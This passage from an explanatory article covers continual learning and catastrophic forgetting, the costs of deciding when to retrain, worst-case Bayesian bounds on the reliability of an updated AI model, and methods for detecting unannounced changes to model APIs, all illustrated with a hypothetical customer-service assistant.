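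Most of the improvement came from the market data. Adapting the trees to the company reduced the mean absolute error by a further 4% but increased the root mean squared error by 4%. Hierarchical credibility trained on the market data was nearly as accurate as the market-trained trees, with errors 3% to 6% higher. It did much worse when trained on both market and company data, which Dutang and colleagues attribute to too much weight on the company's own record.

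The comparison covers one insurer and one test year, so the small differences may be due to chance. The credibility models also required continuous variables to be grouped into three or four bands, which loses information. They weren't simpler to use here either, since choosing the best hierarchy took up to 245 hours of computing on the validation data, while fitting one set of boosted trees took about a minute.

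### A blend of weights is not a blend of behaviour

The analogy with credibility fails in a model with more than one layer. A tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another will multiply it by 4 in total whether the weights are 4 and 1 or 1 and 4. Halfway between these two settings, the weights are 2.5 and 2.5 and the network multiplies by 6.25, so blending two models that behave identically has produced one that behaves differently. Elastic weight consolidation reduces this danger by keeping the important weights close to their old values, where the quadratic penalty is a fair approximation, but a long series of updates can still move them far away.

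Blending old and new behaviour isn't always desirable either. If a company has cut its refund period from 30 days to 14, an assistant that answers "22 days" is wrong under both policies.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether changes in weights predict forgetting. They trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The change in weights, scaled by Fisher information as in elastic weight consolidation, explained 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the change in the network's answers on the digits, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, explained 96%. KL divergence is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ. In language models with 3 billion weights, trained on mathematics, science questions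 or the use of software tools, KL divergence on the new task explained 71%.

They also found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it produces itself, caused less forgetting than training on answers from elsewhere. Its advantage came from staying close to what the model would already have said. In the digit experiment, training on outside answers chosen to be as close as possible to the model's own caused even less forgetting.

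*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation across its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. It estimated the divergence from only 100 examples, so noise may partly explain the weaker link. The company can use a large change in the assistant's answers as a warning, but a small change doesn't show that an update is safe.

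### Recent results with language models

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested the older remedies at a much larger scale. They trained language models with 3 billion weights on web pages from May 2013 and then updated them every month until July 2024. For comparison, they retrained a model from scratch about every two years on all the data available by then. The table shows each approach's error in predicting text, relative to a model trained from scratch on data up to July 2024. Lower scores are better, and a negative score means the approach predicted text better than that model.

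| Method | Older web pages | Current web pages | Current maths answers | Current PyTorch manuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.030 | −0.002 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.069 |
| Half replay, with shrinking updates | −0.002 | 0.016 | −0.019 | 0.070 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | −0.028 | 0.057 |

Elastic weight consolidation prevented about a third of the forgetting of older web pages. Spending half of each month's training on old data (replay) and making progressively smaller weight updates prevented nearly all of it. This combination nearly matched the periodic retraining on older pages and beat it on current ones, with 2.6 times less computation.

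But replay did harm where the subject changed quickly. Mathematics changes slowly, so old pages remained useful. PyTorch, a programming toolkit first released in 2016, changed so fast that replaying old pages hurt performance, and the model trained only on new data did best. The share of replay is therefore a kind of credibility weight for past data, and the right share depends on how fast the subject changes, as in Jones and Gerber's formula. A single share for the whole model can't suit every subject, since the company's assistant may need to retain the steps for resetting a password but drop last year's refund policy.

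Retraining only a model's final layer, which turns its internal representation into an answer, can reverse some forgetting. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on a series of classification tasks, such as recognising a customer's request. The final layer seemed to show severe forgetting. The researchers then froze the rest of the model and trained a new final layer. If the earlier training had used replay or distillation (imitating the old model's outputs), this closed 96% to 99% of the performance gap with a model trained on all tasks together. After plain training on one task at a time, it closed about three quarters of the gap. A deployed model will still give customers poor answers until someone retrains that layer.

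Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, also locate much of the forgetting near the output. A language model has a set of output weights for each token, which is a word or part of a word. They found that forgetting was concentrated in the output weights of tokens that seldom appear in the new data. A small change to the training algorithm removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable, without any old data. Editing the same weights after training recovered less than 5%, so an operator who wants this benefit has to plan for it before the update.

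### Training on the record in use

In these experiments, somebody had chosen the data. An operator that wants its model to learn continually from its own work must also choose which conversations it learns from. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated this with small language models that handled 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The study covers 127 runs of up to a simulated year.

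Models that judged their own work improved at first and then declined. Kongsilp also tried a separate model that judged each attempt from the simulated user's reaction. One version misclassified polite resignation as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after training on these failed attempts on the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to a model trained on true outcomes. By day 60, they had fallen to the level of the models that judged themselves, although their training examples still included almost no failures. Kongsilp links this decline to the small number of training examples.

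Across 97 two-week runs on a simulated shopping site, the share of failures among the accepted attempts strongly predicted the final result (rank correlation −0.81). In a simulated customer-service task, users couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked, and 80% of the accepted attempts were failures that the user had thanked it for. The models had at most 1.7 billion weights, and larger ones may judge better, but they still couldn't learn from a customer's thanks what the customer didn't know.

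The hypothetical company has human reviewers, so its 16 corrections are probably sound. But they are few, and if most concern refunds, they are also unbalanced. Kongsilp warns that such data may narrow a model's skills. Adding correct answers from the other 384 conversations would be a simple form of replay.

### The updated model as a new object

After the update, the company has to assess an assistant it has never observed in use. It can't rely on the 16 corrected conversations, because the assistant may have learned those answers without learning the policy behind them.

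After an update, the company can confirm a large improvement in a known weak spot long before it can rule out unexpected damage elsewhere. If one refund answer in ten were still wrong, 30 correct answers in a row would occur only about 4% of the time. But if the update had introduced a fault that affects one conversation in 200, reviewers would need to read about 600 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

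### The cost of retraining

Since each update costs money and creates this uncertainty, the company shouldn't retrain at every sign of trouble. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the timing as a problem of minimising total cost. Let c be the cost of retraining once, e the cost of one error and N the number of predictions per period. With R retrainings,

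total cost = c × R + e × N × (sum of the error rates in all periods)

Dividing by eN leaves one number that describes the price of retraining, α = c / (eN):

relative cost = α × R + sum of the error rates

Suppose the company's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a week, an error costs $5 on average, and retraining costs $5,000 including tests. Errors in every conversation would cost $50,000 a week, so α is 5,000 / 50,000, or 0.1. If retraining would reduce the error rate from 10% to 2%, it saves 0.08 a week in the same units, or $4,000, and pays for itself in about nine days. If the rate has only risen to 3%, retraining saves 0.01 a week, or $500, and takes ten weeks to pay for itself.

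The company doesn't know these future error rates, so Regol and colleagues forecast them from the results of earlier models, each tested on data from its own period and later periods. A simple regression predicts the error rate from the date of training, the date of use, the gap between them and how much the data have changed. The method then estimates a range of likely total costs for retraining now and for keeping the old model. It retrains if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining, so the choice depends on which option's bad outcome would cost less.

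They tested the forecaster on five real datasets (electricity prices, flight delays, fake reviews, game reviews and wildlife photographs) and two artificial ones. Averaged over a range of retraining costs, its cost was the lowest on six of the seven. An earlier cost-aware method, CARA, had a slightly lower cost on flight delays. The forecaster's advantage over the next best method was 18% on wildlife photographs and 5% on electricity prices, but less than 0.1% on fake reviews.

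The electricity data show why drift alarms are a poor guide to retraining. "Perfect foresight" is the best retraining schedule for someone who knows all future error rates.

| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Cost | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN, 5% level | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| Forecaster | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Perfect foresight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

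ADWIN, the adaptive window described earlier, retrained the model once on average regardless of the cost, which was too often when retraining was expensive and far too rarely when it was cheap. Its threshold depends on the strength of the evidence for a change, which doesn't show whether retraining is worth the money. Raising the false alarm level from 5% to 50% hardly helped, because the average only rose to 1.2 retrainings. The comparison is slightly unfair to ADWIN, because it monitored the mix of right answers in the data and not the model's errors.

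The forecaster also needs a history of earlier models and data, which covered seven periods in the main experiments. It assumes that future models will age in roughly the same way as past ones, a pattern that a sudden change in refund policy would break. Most of the models in the experiments were small and quick to retrain, unlike a large language model.

### Katz's threshold

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, offers a rule that needs less data. Ideally, Katz argues, a model would update its beliefs with every observation, as in Bayesian online learning. In practice the deployed model stays frozen between training runs and accumulates what he calls learning debt. An operator should retrain when

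P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost

P(shift) is the probability that the process behind the data has changed. The churn cost is the cost of retraining when nothing has changed, including engineers' time and the risk of new faults. The bias cost is the loss from keeping a stale model after a real change. In Katz's example, retraining costs about $1,000 and a stale model costs $500 a day, so retraining is worthwhile if the operator expects the model to otherwise stay stale for more than two days. This assumes the shift is certain. If the probability of a shift were 50%, the break-even point would be four days.

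If the company plans to replace its assistant in ten weeks anyway, an error rate of 10% instead of 2% would cost it $4,000 a week, or $40,000 in all. Retraining costs $5,000, so Katz's threshold is $5,000/$40,000, or 12.5%.

Katz lists a third cost that the inequality leaves out, the cost of retraining after a real shift, and says that such retraining avoids "most" of the bias cost. Let C be the churn cost, B the bias cost, R this third cost and f the fraction of the bias cost that retraining avoids. With probability p of a shift, keeping the model costs p × B on average, and retraining costs (1 − p) × C + p × (R + (1 − f) × B). Retraining is cheaper when

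p > C / (C + f × B − R)

This reduces to Katz's rule only if retraining costs the same in both cases (R = C) and removes the whole loss at once (f = 1). If it removes only half of the loss, the most that refitting could remove in one of Brauer and colleagues' simulations, the company's threshold doubles to 25%. A small chance of an expensive fault can raise the threshold more. If the new version has a 2% chance of introducing a fault that costs $500,000, C and R both rise by $10,000, and the threshold is 37.5% even if retraining removes the whole loss at once.

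The rule also requires the probability of a shift, which a drift test doesn't provide. The test only measures how rare the company's ten late errors would be if nothing had changed. Suppose the record is ten times as likely after a shift as without one. If the company thought beforehand that a shift had a 1% chance, the probability is now 9% and the company should keep the assistant. If it had just launched a product and put the chance at 10%, the probability is now 53% and it should retrain. Katz recommends this kind of adjustment around launches and policy changes, but the decision then depends heavily on a figure the company may have to guess.

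The inequality also omits the option of waiting for more evidence. Under the rule, the company would retrain for $5,000 if the probability of a shift is 20%. Suppose another week of reviews would settle whether the error rate is 2% or 10%. If there had been a shift, waiting would cost $9,000 (a week of errors plus the retraining). Otherwise it would cost nothing, so the average cost would be $1,800.

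Finally, the threshold concerns only change. If the assistant had been giving wrong answers to one customer in ten since its release, the probability of a shift could be close to zero, and the company would never retrain it under this rule. Katz's framework assumes that the model was the best available when it was last trained, so the company would first have to compare the assistant with its earlier deployments, as an actuary would.

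## Worst-case reasoning about reliability

The calculation of when to retrain included a 2% chance that the new version would introduce a fault costing $500,000. The company has no good way of knowing that probability. Suppose its worst fear is a leak, in which the assistant reveals one customer's personal details to another. Reviewers found no leaks in the 400 conversations they reviewed or in the earlier deployments. The observed leak rate and the actuary's prior estimate are then both zero, so their weighted average is zero whatever the credibility weight, although nobody believes that leaks are impossible.

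Reliability engineers assess systems such as the software that shuts down nuclear reactors. For failures like a leak, they look for a failure rate that they can be confident the system doesn't exceed, because they think a best estimate is the wrong target. A best estimate works for an insurer, whose overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel out. It also works for ordinary errors, because the company can correct its estimate as more of them come in, but the first leak may already be a disaster.

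They also doubt that anyone can justify the full prior that a Bayesian analysis needs. Suppose the company settled on a prior mean of 1 leak in 1,000 conversations. It would still need the Bühlmann constant, K, which it can't estimate from records without leaks. After 10,000 clean conversations, a K of 1,000 would give an estimate of 9 leaks per 100,000 conversations, and a K of 100 would give 1. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that such choices do little harm when data are plentiful but can determine the conclusion when there are few failures or none.

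### The limits of a clean record

If a system fails on a proportion p of cases, independently of one another, the chance of n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. An assessor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate is given by

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 400 clean conversations, the limit is 0.75%. The company's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a week, so the reviewers' clean record is compatible with up to 75 leaks a week.

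The same rule explains the RAND Corporation's well-known figure for driverless cars, which Zhao and colleagues use as a benchmark. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, its maker would need 275 million miles without a death (3 / 0.0000000109).

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated how long a clean record is likely to continue. They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and that the assessor has no reason to favour any rate beforehand. After a time t₀ without a failure,

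P(no failure in the next t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for another 10,000 is about one in 11. By this formula, 400 clean conversations would give the company a 4% chance of getting through next week's 10,000 without a leak.

An assessor with good reasons for optimism can start from a better prior, but most of the confidence then comes from that prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that should have even odds of running for a million hours without failing, but can be tested for only a thousand. To conclude that it meets the requirement, the assessor would have to believe before the test that it came close to doing so. A developer's good track record seldom justifies so strong a belief. If n earlier products all met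 the requirement, and the assessor began with no view about the developer, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that the new product will miss the requirement, even if it is similar to the old ones.

Engineers still often argue that a system is safe because it has worked well for a long time. The international safety standard IEC 61508 calls such a system "proven in use". *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of nearly 500,000 hours without a failure, which would support 99% confidence in 100,000 hours. Strictly, this is 99% confidence that the average failure rate is below one per 100,000 hours. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance of no failures in the next 100,000 hours is only a little over 80%.

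The argument also requires that the software stayed the same throughout, that its future use will match its past use, and that somebody noticed every failure. According to the chapter, these conditions are so strict that the standard's guidance hardly ever applies to software. Relaxing them slightly doesn't help, because a small change in use can make software behave completely differently. The company's assistant would be unlikely to meet any of them, because its supplier may update it, customers' questions change, and reviewers read only a small share of the conversations.

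### The worst prior that fits the evidence

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference. This method reports the worst conclusion from any prior that fits a few defensible beliefs, so the assessor doesn't have to specify a full prior.

Suppose that tests, together with limits on which customer records the assistant can open, make the company 90% confident that leaks occur in at most 1 conversation in 10,000. This doesn't specify how much lower the rate might be, or how high it might be if the company is wrong. For an upper bound on the expected leak rate, the worst prior puts 90% probability on exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest rate allowed, and the remaining 10% on a single higher rate, z.

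Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, give the general formula. If the assessor has confidence 1 − α that the rate is at most y, then after n clean cases the expected rate is at most

[(1 − α) × y × (1 − y)^n + α × z × (1 − z)^n] / [(1 − α) × (1 − y)^n + α × (1 − z)^n]

This is the average of y and z, each weighted by its prior probability and by the chance that it would have produced a clean record. The assessor chooses the z that maximizes this average. Values of z close to 1 have little effect because the clean record practically rules them out, as do values close to y because they are hardly worse than y. The worst z lies in between and falls as the record grows.

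| Clean conversations | Worst value of z | Upper limit on expected leaks per 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,001 |
| 40 | 2.5% | 10.7 |
| 400 | 0.27% | 2.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.036% | 1.1 |

After 400 clean conversations, the company should expect at most two leaks a week. An assessor who thought every leak rate equally likely beforehand would expect 25. But the company's limit can't fall below one leak a week, however long the record stays clean, because its stated belief allows a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. To claim a lower limit, the company would need evidence to support a belief about lower rates.

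The worst prior also depends on the claim. If the company wanted confidence that the leak rate was below 1 in 1,000, the worst place for the doubtful 10% would be just above 1 in 1,000, however long the record was. Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who reuses the worst prior for one claim on another will get results that are too optimistic.

### Confidence that a replacement is no worse

An operator replacing a system usually knows much more about the old one than the new one. A no-worse-than claim is a stated degree of confidence that the new system fails no more often than the old. Regulators already use similar ideas without quantifying them. In the United States, the maker of a new medical device can get simplified approval by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French law requires a changed railway system to be at least as safe as before.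 In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) see a common structure in these arguments and in "proven in use" arguments.

Littlewood and colleagues worked out how much such a claim is worth. Suppose the old system is known to fail on 1 case in 1,000, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. If it is no worse, its rate is at most 0.001. If it is worse, nothing in the assessor's beliefs limits how much worse, so it may fail every time. The new system's expected failure rate is therefore at most

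0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009

This is about 100 times the old system's rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. More data about the old system can't reduce that doubt.

Testing the new system reduces the limit quickly. In a slightly harder case, the assessor is only 99% confident that the old system's rate is at most 0.001. The limit on the new system's rate is then 0.111 before any tests, 0.005 after ten clean tests and 0.00104 after 1,000. It never falls below 0.001, because a system that is "no worse" may be exactly as bad. To get a lower limit, the assessor needs some belief that the old system's rate was much lower than 0.001. If the assessor sees a 50% chance that the old system had no faults, 10,000 clean tests reduce the limit to about 0.00004. That belief would not be credible for a language model, but it might be for a small program that checks the model's answers.

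Littlewood and colleagues know of no case where anyone has quantified such confidence. They expect it to be high, but below 100%, when engineers have added safety checks to an existing system. A new component can meet its own specification and still make the whole system less reliable if the specification misstates the system's requirements. The same reasoning applies when a system stays the same but its surroundings change. Engineers reused Ariane 4's inertial platform in the Ariane 5 rocket, wrongly believing that its new environment was no more demanding.

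### Why the old system's record makes an optimistic prior

Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is optimistic for the company to use its beliefs about the old assistant as the prior for a new one, even if it is certain that the new assistant leaks no more often than the old one.

Suppose the old assistant's leak rate was equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. If the company uses this as the prior for the new assistant, 100 conversations without a leak practically rule out the higher rate, and the expected rate is about 1 in 10,000. But the improvement may have reduced a rate of 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. An assistant with that rate would get through 100 conversations without a leak 37% of the time. After 100 clean conversations, the chance that the new assistant has that rate would still be 27%, and its expected leak rate would be about 28 in 10,000. The improvement would have made a serious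 fault harder to detect because it occurs less often.

The gap grows with the amount of testing. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old system's failure rate has a smooth Beta distribution with a mean of about 1 in 1,000, and the new system is known with certainty to be no worse. The table compares their worst-case results with the results of using the old distribution as the prior, in expected failures per 10,000 cases.

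| Clean tests | Old distribution as prior | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.83 | 1.38 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

An actuary who takes the prior from earlier deployments can still get a good estimate on average, but that estimate is not a safe upper limit just because the new system is an improvement.

### Old evidence and new evidence

The old system's clean record can also count as evidence about the new one. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) study a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They assume 80% confidence that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios in winter, the same confidence in that limit for summer, and 90% confidence that the car fails no more often in summer than in winter. They justify the 90% by the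 fact that 14% of winter scenarios have adverse conditions, compared with 9% of summer scenarios.

The claim is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the paper reports a worst-case confidence of 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 0.899, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less. The car's software stays the same throughout, and the paper leaves software changes to future work.

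The paper omits the proof, and its figures appear to be too high for a true worst case. This prior is consistent with all three beliefs:

| Probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Every scenario | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Never | Just over 1 in 1,000 |

With the same evidence from both seasons, it gives a confidence of only 0.847, compared with a worst case of 0.827 without the winter evidence. By this calculation, the 1,000 winter scenarios count for about as much as 160 summer ones. The prior is also rather absurd, since a car that failed in every winter scenario would have been taken off the road. An assessor could exclude it by stating one more belief.

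Credibility theory also limits how much other systems' experience can count. In Bühlmann's formula, the prior for the assistant is worth 783 conversations, no matter how many the company has reviewed from earlier deployments. That number reflects how much those deployments actually differed, whereas the limit in conservative Bayesian inference comes from the assessor's stated doubts and changes with the claim. The rate of 1,000 old scenarios to 120 new ones therefore cannot be applied to another system.

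Under worst-case reasoning, a better old record can even count against the new system. Zhao and colleagues consider a car whose first version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which together with strong prior beliefs is just enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. The second version then needs this many death-free miles of its own:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
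|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs far more miles than the old one did, because the assessor had direct reasons to trust the old version but trusts the new one only by comparison. If the old version then drove billions more miles without a death, the new version would eventually need even more miles. Such a record would make it more likely that the old version was exceptionally safe, and therefore that the new one was worse.

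### Counting the record before a fix

After a failure, an operator usually fixes the fault and has to decide whether the earlier record still counts. Littlewood and Wright (1997) addressed this question in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, after discussions about a nuclear reactor's protection system. The software had to handle a long series of demands, which are situations where it should shut the reactor down. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, 4,602 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 demands.

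One proposal was to treat the software as new after each fix and repeat the same test. This ignored the failure, so even a bad system would eventually pass by luck if the operator kept repeating the test. The proposal seemed cautious because it also gave no credit for earlier successes.

Littlewood and Wright instead count the whole record and assume the fix leaves the failure rate unchanged. A record with one failure then needs 6,635 demands in total, no matter when the failure occurs.

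| Demand on which the system fails | Clean demands needed after the fix |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

Restarting the count from zero is therefore too lenient if the failure came before demand 2,033. To be 95% confident that leaks occur in fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 conversations without a leak. If reviewers found a leak in conversation 200 and engineers fixed the cause, the company would need about 4,500 more without a leak.

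Littlewood and Wright prefer a stricter requirement, stated as the chance of completing a given number of future demands without a failure. For a 99% chance of completing the next 46 without one, the software must again pass 4,602 test demands in a row, but a single failure during testing raises the total to 9,229. Even if the failure came on the last demand of the first test, the second test would be slightly longer than the first.

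One reason to give no credit for the fix is that the fault may have contributed very little to the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Wright admit that their method may not be cautious enough, because a fix can introduce a new and worse fault. This danger is greater for an AI model because of catastrophic forgetting.

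### Pessimism and decisions

The obvious objection to these worst-case limits is that no business could operate under them. If an operator who is 90% confident that a replacement is an improvement must still allow for an expected failure rate of 10%, they would never replace anything. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, repeated some of Littlewood and Wright's calculations with worst-case priors and found that the software needed roughly five to ten times as many demands. In one case, the number of demands required without a failure rose from 4,602 to 46,861. If the assessor states too few beliefs, a single failure can reduce the worst-case chance of future success to zero, however many successes there have been.

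Salako and Muhammad reply that this zero isn't too pessimistic, because the assessor's evidence doesn't rule it out. Anyone who finds the worst prior absurd presumably has a reason, and can add it to the stated beliefs. Their large numbers also come from very weak beliefs, since they gave rates below 1 in 10,000 a probability of only 1 in 10,000 to match Littlewood and Wright's assumption that all rates are equally likely.

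Stronger prior beliefs can reduce the testing needed in the worst case to less than the rule of three requires. Zhao and colleagues assume 90% confidence, before any road tests, that a driverless car is 100 times as safe as a human driver. The car then needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to give 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The prior odds are 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, so the evidence only has to roughly double them. If the initial confidence is 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the car needs 476 million miles.

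This answers the charge of pessimism but makes the result depend heavily on the 90%. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how wrong a thorough safety assessment can be. A company that wanted to release its assistant could claim more confidence than it had, but the claim would be explicit, so others could question it. They could also calculate how much confidence the company's conclusion required. Suppose the old system failed on 1 case in 1,000, and the company said before any tests that the new one's expected failure rate was at most twice that. If its only evidence was a claim that the new system was no worse than the old one, it would need to be 99.9% confident in that claim.

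A worst-case limit can guide a decision when there is a minimum standard to meet. Salako and Muhammad describe a rule under which the assessor accepts a system if its worst-case chance of handling the next m cases without a failure is high enough. The limit is much less useful for weighing costs. Two leaks a week is the most the company should expect under its stated beliefs, so multiplying it by the cost of a leak could greatly exaggerate the loss from keeping the assistant. For ordinary errors, which are frequent and cost little each, the credibility estimate is a better basis for that calculation.

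When no realistic amount of testing would be enough, engineers can change the design so that they need to prove less. The textbook chapter describes a method by Littlewood and John Rushby for systems in which a complex main channel does the work and a very simple second channel can bring the system to a safe state. Suppose the main channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the second channel has any fault at all. Allowing a further 1 in 100,000 for causes that defeat both, the chance of a dangerous failure is about

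0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000011

or 1.1 in 100,000. The company could similarly add a small program that blocks any answer containing another customer's details. It would then need only a modest claim about the assistant and a strong one about a program simple enough to check thoroughly. But if the assistant and the program both relied on the same faulty record of who the customer was, the leak would get past both.

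## How much of the old record survives a model change

Suppose the company learns that its supplier replaced the assistant's underlying model after conversation 300. The first 300 conversations, and the earlier deployments behind the 2% prior, may no longer be good evidence about the assistant that customers now use. A new system prompt or tool could cause the same problem. The four approaches differ in how they handle the old evidence because they make different assumptions about how an update affects the risk.

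### What each approach assumes

Pooling all 400 conversations gives an estimated error rate of 2.7%, on the assumption that the update left the underlying rate unchanged. Restarting the record at conversation 301 treats the updated assistant as one more deployment of the usual kind, so the 2% prior still counts as 783 conversations with 15.66 errors. Adding the 10 errors from the 100 conversations after the update gives only (15.66 + 10) / (783 + 100), or 2.9%.

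After a monitor raises an alarm, a statistician treats the old record only as a baseline for detecting the change. They estimate the new rate from the new data alone, which gives 10% with a wide margin of error. A specialist in continual learning would expect most of the old behaviour to survive if the new training kept the model close to its old answers, but a company that rents its model usually can't find out how the supplier trained it. A reliability assessor gives the old record credit only through a claim that the updated model is no worse than the old one.

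A provider can also change an assistant while the model's weights and name stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, list changes to system prompts, safety classifiers, document retrieval, access to tools, and the routing of requests between models. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that an operator should assess the whole system, including the rules for when to look something up or pass a request to a person. On that view, a new tool can make the assistant a different risk even if the model is identical.

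### Changes that nobody announces

The company may not know that the model has changed. Public concern about this dates from 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 several months apart. The later releases were better at some tasks and worse at others, as Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) recount in *You've Changed*. But those releases were openly different versions, so the comparison couldn't show whether providers also change a model without saying so.

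In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes of that kind. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (each one provider's service for one model) and asked for one token in reply. These endpoints return the log probabilities of the most likely candidates along with the token. The numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because requests share hardware, so the researchers compared averages over adjacent 24-hour windows and flagged only very large jumps. In laboratory tests, the method could often detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 or more for the older methods they tried.

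Researchers monitored 10 providers for over four months and collected more than 1.7 million responses. They found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints at seven providers. The overall rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, ranging from 2.2 at Fireworks to none at OpenAI over 6.9 endpoint-years of monitoring. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't answer, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected stability because anyone can download the original.

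No provider confirmed any of these changes, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. It also works only where the provider returns log probabilities, which 23% of the reachable endpoints on a large marketplace did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method, by some of the same researchers, that needs only the output. Hourly monitoring with it costs more, about $2.20 a year at the same prices. The method uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens have almost the same probability. At the lowest randomness setting, the model still alternates between the two, but even a tiny change to its weights tends to make it choose the same one every time. The researchers found such prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints. In an earlier run, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and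 found lasting changes on eight. One change matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

By another measure, OpenAI's systems seem to change all the time. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, recorded the "system fingerprint" attached to OpenAI's replies, a code for the configuration that served the request. They sent 69,600 identical requests to six model names over two months, and each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes. Even names with a fixed date did this, though many researchers treat them as permanent versions. The study covers a later period than the one in which Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at OpenAI, but the two results would be compatible even if the periods had been the same, because a provider can reconfigure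 its servers constantly without noticeably altering what the model says. Since the codes change so often, an operator who discarded its record at every new code would never build one up.

Tests can also disagree about whether two systems are the same. *AgentProv* (2026) compares nine endpoints, some with hidden system prompts added by the provider, with the models their providers claim to serve. A test based on the model's choice of tools accepted seven of the nine as genuine. Of two tests based on its text, one accepted one endpoint and the other accepted two. The tool test may be less sensitive, but a hidden prompt could well change a model's wording without changing its actions. In that case, the company could still rely on its record of wrong refunds after such a change, but not on its record of rude replies.

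Outright substitution is easier to detect. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested for it by asking models about facts at the edge of their knowledge, where their mistakes are as repeatable as their correct answers. They found that 7 of 28 endpoints were statistically inconsistent with the model they were supposed to serve. Once a reference for the genuine model exists, an audit costs about $0.67 even for GPT-6 Astra.

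### Writing a change into the credibility model

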